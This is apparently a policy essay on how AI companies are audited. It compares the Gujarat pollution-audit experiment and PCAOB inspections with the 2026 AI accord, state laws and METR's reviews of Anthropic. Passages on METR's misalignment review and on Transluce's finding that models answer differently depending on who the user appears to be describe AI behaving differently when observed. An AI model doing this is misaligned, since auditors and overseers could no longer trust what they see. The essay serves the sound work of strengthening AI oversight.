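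Some rules are also easier to enforce than others. Software can check whether a model's hash is on an approved list without any judgement. Deciding whether somebody used the model for a forbidden purpose may require another AI model to read the conversation, and that model can raise false alarms or be misled by the text. A rule that the model in use must be the one that was evaluated is therefore among the easier rules to enforce between rivals.

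Cankaya proposes first testing the system to learn which faults are common, then agreeing on a series of steps that each reveal more information, until investigators can attribute a mismatch to error or malice. The working paper does not specify the steps, partly because they are a political matter. The two governments would need to agree on them before the first serious mismatch, because afterwards one government may have a strong interest in calling the mismatch a fault.

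## Who chooses, pays and checks the human auditor

Suppose every technical check in the running example succeeds, so customers know that the weights with the hash 3ad9 scored 92 on a secret test and are answering them now. Somebody still had to choose the test, set the pass mark and decide that a model above it is safe enough to sell. If the score means that the model refused 92% of dangerous requests, it complied with the other 8%. That may be tolerable if the requests were for insults, but may not be if they were for instructions to make a virus. No hash or proof can settle which failures are tolerable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that there is little agreement about which risks are important or how they might arise.

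Human auditors make these decisions, along with smaller ones that outsiders rarely see, such as whom to interview and whether to spend another week on an odd result. An auditor who wants to please the company can make each decision in its favour without writing anything false.

In most industries the company under audit chooses the auditor, pays the fee and supplies the documents. A company that can replace a strict auditor with a lenient one comes close to controlling the trust root. Auditors have a reason to be lenient even if the company never asks, because they know that favourable reports bring repeat business.

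Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison between two rating agencies, one that the rated companies pay and one that investors pay. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. The two agencies may have differed in other ways too, so Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment.

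### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. In the system that Duflo and colleagues studied, each factory hired a private auditor, who visited three times, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

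Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but doing one properly at a textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors therefore can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers and the regulator changed the rules for about half of 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, which they picked at random. The new rules applied to the audits for 2009 and 2010:

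- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings agreed with the colleges' readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

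Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of factories under the old rules, whose auditors did not expect it. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles were above the legal limit, while the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors had put most of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a factory passes without its readings looking suspiciously low.

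| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particle readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still recorded far more particle readings just under the limit than the colleges did.

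A separate survey about six months after the last audit visits found that factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the improvement at the dirtiest ones. Those factories risked the most from an honest report, because the regulator reserves its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one factory in ten.

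### Which change did the work

The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every factory under the new rules got all of them. But its results count against the explanation that the new rules simply attracted more honest auditors. Nine firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules at once, and these same firms reported higher pollution when a factory could not choose or pay them and somebody might repeat their measurements.

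Duflo and colleagues also found signs that paying auditors for accuracy further improved reporting in the second year, though this evidence does not come from a randomized comparison.

Their theory is that each part depends on the others. A higher fee does little if nobody repeats the measurements, because a factory can still pay the auditor on the side. Repeated measurements give weak incentives if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. Random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of an audit. Nobody has tested these combinations separately, but the theory is a reason not to expect the same result from adopting only the cheapest part.

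Gujarat already had certification, a limit on how long an audit firm could serve one client, and penalties for lying. These safeguards are also commonly proposed for AI auditors, but in Gujarat they had not worked while the factories chose and paid their auditors.

### A permanent check on accountants

The colleges in Gujarat checked the auditors for two years. The United States has a permanent body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), that inspects the firms that audit companies listed on the stock market. Congress created it in 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Listed companies still choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

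The PCAOB inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and otherwise once every three years. Inspectors pick some finished audits, often ones that look risky, and read the working papers. They record a Part I.A deficiency, the most serious kind, when the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. A deficiency does not necessarily mean that the company's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) points out in its report on Deloitte.

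Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* gives the rates for the four largest firms up to 2024. Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026) gives the latest rates.

| Year of inspection | Audits by the four largest firms with a serious deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
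| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

In 2025, inspectors found serious deficiencies in 5% of the audits they reviewed at Deloitte and at Ernst & Young, 9% at PricewaterhouseCoopers and 13% at KPMG. Deloitte's figure represents three of 64 audits and KPMG's, according to PCAOB (2026), eight of 64, a difference that could easily be chance. The next two firms by size did much worse, with 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton. Across all the firms it inspected, PCAOB reported a rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% the year before. Audits of brokerage firms were worse still, with faults in 66% of them in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

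The sudden improvement at the largest firms has raised suspicion. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that if the trend since 2022 had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 17%. The regulator published a study explaining the previous year's improvement but not this one. Ellis (2026), in *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms*, writes that the board's leadership was replaced and its budget cut in the past year, under pressure from the Trump administration to deregulate.

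The published rates don't show whether the audits got better or the inspections got more lenient. To find out, somebody would have to reinspect a sample of the same audits. Even so, the inspections give outsiders years of figures on how often auditors sign opinions without enough evidence, and nobody produces comparable figures for AI auditors.

### What the AI companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on AI safety. According to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), each company promised to set up internal controls, have an "independent external auditor" assess whether the controls work, and form a board committee to evaluate the reports. The accord is voluntary, but its text leaves open the possibility of making these steps law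 later.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Rivals would have a motive to find each other's faults, but the accord has each company bring in its own auditor.

The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some at a later meeting with the government's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

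| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee that reviews compliance | End of January 2027 |

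A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing the work. It can also hire the auditor a month before it has written the standards the auditor is supposed to check.

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the work, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could assess controls it helped a company design, or accept a brief so narrow that it leaves out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance and might gain business from stricter rules about who may offer it, but the gaps are real. Under the accord, an AI company may choose its auditor, set the fee and decide what the auditor looks at. The factories in Gujarat could also choose and pay their auditors.

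### State laws

Several states have gone further. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes four measures from 2026. The group has an interest in these measures because it advised on the Illinois bill and testified on the California bills.

- In Illinois, SB 315 requires developers of the most advanced models to have an independent audit every year, with rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results.
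- In California, SB 813 asks a state agency to convene working groups that will write standards for AI auditors.
- Also in California, AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and bars anyone who is not on it from offering audits.
- In Virginia, HB 797 tells a state commission to study how to license auditors and recommend legislation.

California's earlier law, SB 53, is looser. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies get powers to verify the companies' claims.

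A New York City law passed in 2021 requires audits of AI hiring tools, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites research suggesting that the law's scope was too narrow to change much of what employers do. The newer state laws deal with auditors' qualifications and access, but as the Transparency Coalition describes them, they all let the developer choose and pay the auditor.

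Laws also need a scale for how thorough an audit was. AVERI, the non-profit that ran the double-blind test of Gemini, has proposed four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checking that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. A customer could then distinguish a week of reading documents from a year of direct access, even if both audits reached the same favourable conclusion.

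### METR and Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's account of its own risks more than once in 2026. In August Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on whether its models might cause a catastrophe. One part covers misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argues there that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely.

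METR published its review of that part, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing. The reviewers say they made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions.

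Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk, as of July, was low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, rather than because the safeguards or training could be relied on. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the same methods would detect a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

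A reader can compare METR's objections with the public report and judge whether Anthropic's conclusions follow from the evidence it gives. But the reader can't see the missing examples, so has to take METR's word for what they imply. METR, in turn, worked entirely from Anthropic's internal report and had to trust that it described the company's tests and monitoring accurately, so Anthropic controlled the trust root.

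Anthropic's veto makes METR's favourable conclusion weaker evidence than its criticism. Anthropic had no reason to want the criticism published, so its publication is good evidence that METR meant it. But if a company vetoes a harsh review, the public may never learn that the review existed.

METR's next project went much deeper. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time researchers inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as in the period up to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

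This time the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had secured the right to disclose any redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

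When a committee of the British Parliament asked about the redactions, Anthropic refused to hand over the missing material. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, explained in a letter of 4 December that the material could help other AI developers move faster. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off.

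The deeper access revealed details that the public report left out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

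An earlier METR review, from May, suggests an easy way to show a company's influence on its auditor. METR (2026) published both its original review of Anthropic's February report and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

### Assigning auditors and pooling their fees

The six companies that signed the accord could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could use it to pay auditors and assign them to companies at random. No company could then dismiss its auditor for a bad report. The draw would be easy to check if it used a public random number that everyone had agreed on in advance, as when a verifier picks records to recompute.

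Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw from in the first year, while few organisations can audit the most advanced AI. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies and thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team. If only three organisations qualified, each company would know its auditor would be one of them and could try to stay on good terms with all three. The body that assigns auditors would also have to be trusted, since it decides who is on the list. Pooled fees could make it worthwhile for new organisations to enter the field.

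Cost is a weaker objection. METR used two and a half people for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, which costs very little compared with training a leading model. Companies of this size could afford a team many times larger.

### Repeating part of an audit

Two complete audits would double the cost, but repeating a random fifth of the work adds only about a fifth. In Gujarat, random repeats also put pressure on auditors because they filed many readings. If each reading has a 20% chance of being repeated, an auditor who falsifies five has about a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of having at least one repeated. An AI auditor might write only one report a year for one client. If inspectors repeated one report in five, they would usually miss a false one, so it would be better to repeat some of the tests and interviews behind every report.

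Each repeat audit exposes the company's secrets to more people, although double-blind evaluation can reduce this problem for tests of a model. Many judgements in an AI audit are also harder to reproduce than a pollution reading. Two honest auditors with the same instrument should get nearly the same figure for smoke, but they may reasonably disagree about whether a model is likely to deceive its users. In such cases, paying auditors to agree with the second opinion could teach them to guess what a colleague would write.

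The model can mislead both auditors in the same way. Researchers at the non-profit lab Transluce reported in August 2026 that leading models behaved differently depending on who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers to employees of AI companies tended to be more cautious. Factories in Gujarat could similarly behave better for auditors, who arranged their visits in advance, than for the colleges, which arrived unannounced. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it has no sign that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use do not let auditors anticipate new problems.

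### Publishing methods and opening the files

If an auditor publishes its methods before it starts, outsiders can see whether it skipped something, and the company can't quietly narrow the questions when the answers look bad. If the test questions have to stay secret, the auditor can still publish a commitment to them, along with the pass mark and a description of the risks the questions cover.

Direct access to evidence would have improved METR's October review most. An auditor who can collect logs, run tests and pick which records to see no longer depends on the company's summary. With the technical tools, an auditor can compare the hash of the model it is testing with the hash of the model customers receive, instead of asking an employee whether the models match. Chiodo warns that data are not enough and that handing over a million documents can be as useless as handing over none. He thinks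 auditors mainly need access to people.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Chiodo expects that auditors who have a desk at the company and are invited to Friday drinks will find it hard to criticise people who have almost become their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law who also runs a consultancy, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

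*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is already too close to Anthropic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants might disqualify some of METR's staff from auditing Anthropic. This closeness has not stopped METR from reporting unfavourable findings, but a more distant auditor might have been harsher.

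The field is small enough that such ties are hard to avoid. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. Rotating staff regularly and banning auditors from working for a company soon after auditing it would help, but both would shrink the pool of experts further.

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. A bank, by contrast, cannot remove its supervisors. Anthropic has promised evaluators the right to publish and has ruled out removing findings merely because they are unfavourable, but it keeps the right to remove sensitive and proprietary information, and it decides what counts as such. A regulator or court-appointed expert could make that decision instead by reviewing each redaction, which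 could protect trade secrets without letting the company decide what to remove from a report about itself.

### Making auditors liable

Liability works only if the auditor expects somebody to discover a mistake, so it needs to be combined with repeat checks or inspections. The Transparency Coalition cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed because it approved Enron's books, as proof that auditors have a lot to lose, but that risk did not stop Andersen from approving them.

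Making auditors liable for accidents could also drive away the few qualified organisations. A non-profit of METR's size could not pay for the damage from a serious AI accident, and an insurer would struggle to price the risk. Auditors could more easily bear a narrower duty that made them liable for false statements about what they did, such as claiming to have run a test they never ran, but not for an honest forecast that turns out wrong. To punish carelessness as well, a court would need an accepted standard for a competent AI audit. California's working groups have yet to write theirs, and the companies' auditors are due to be in place by 31 December.
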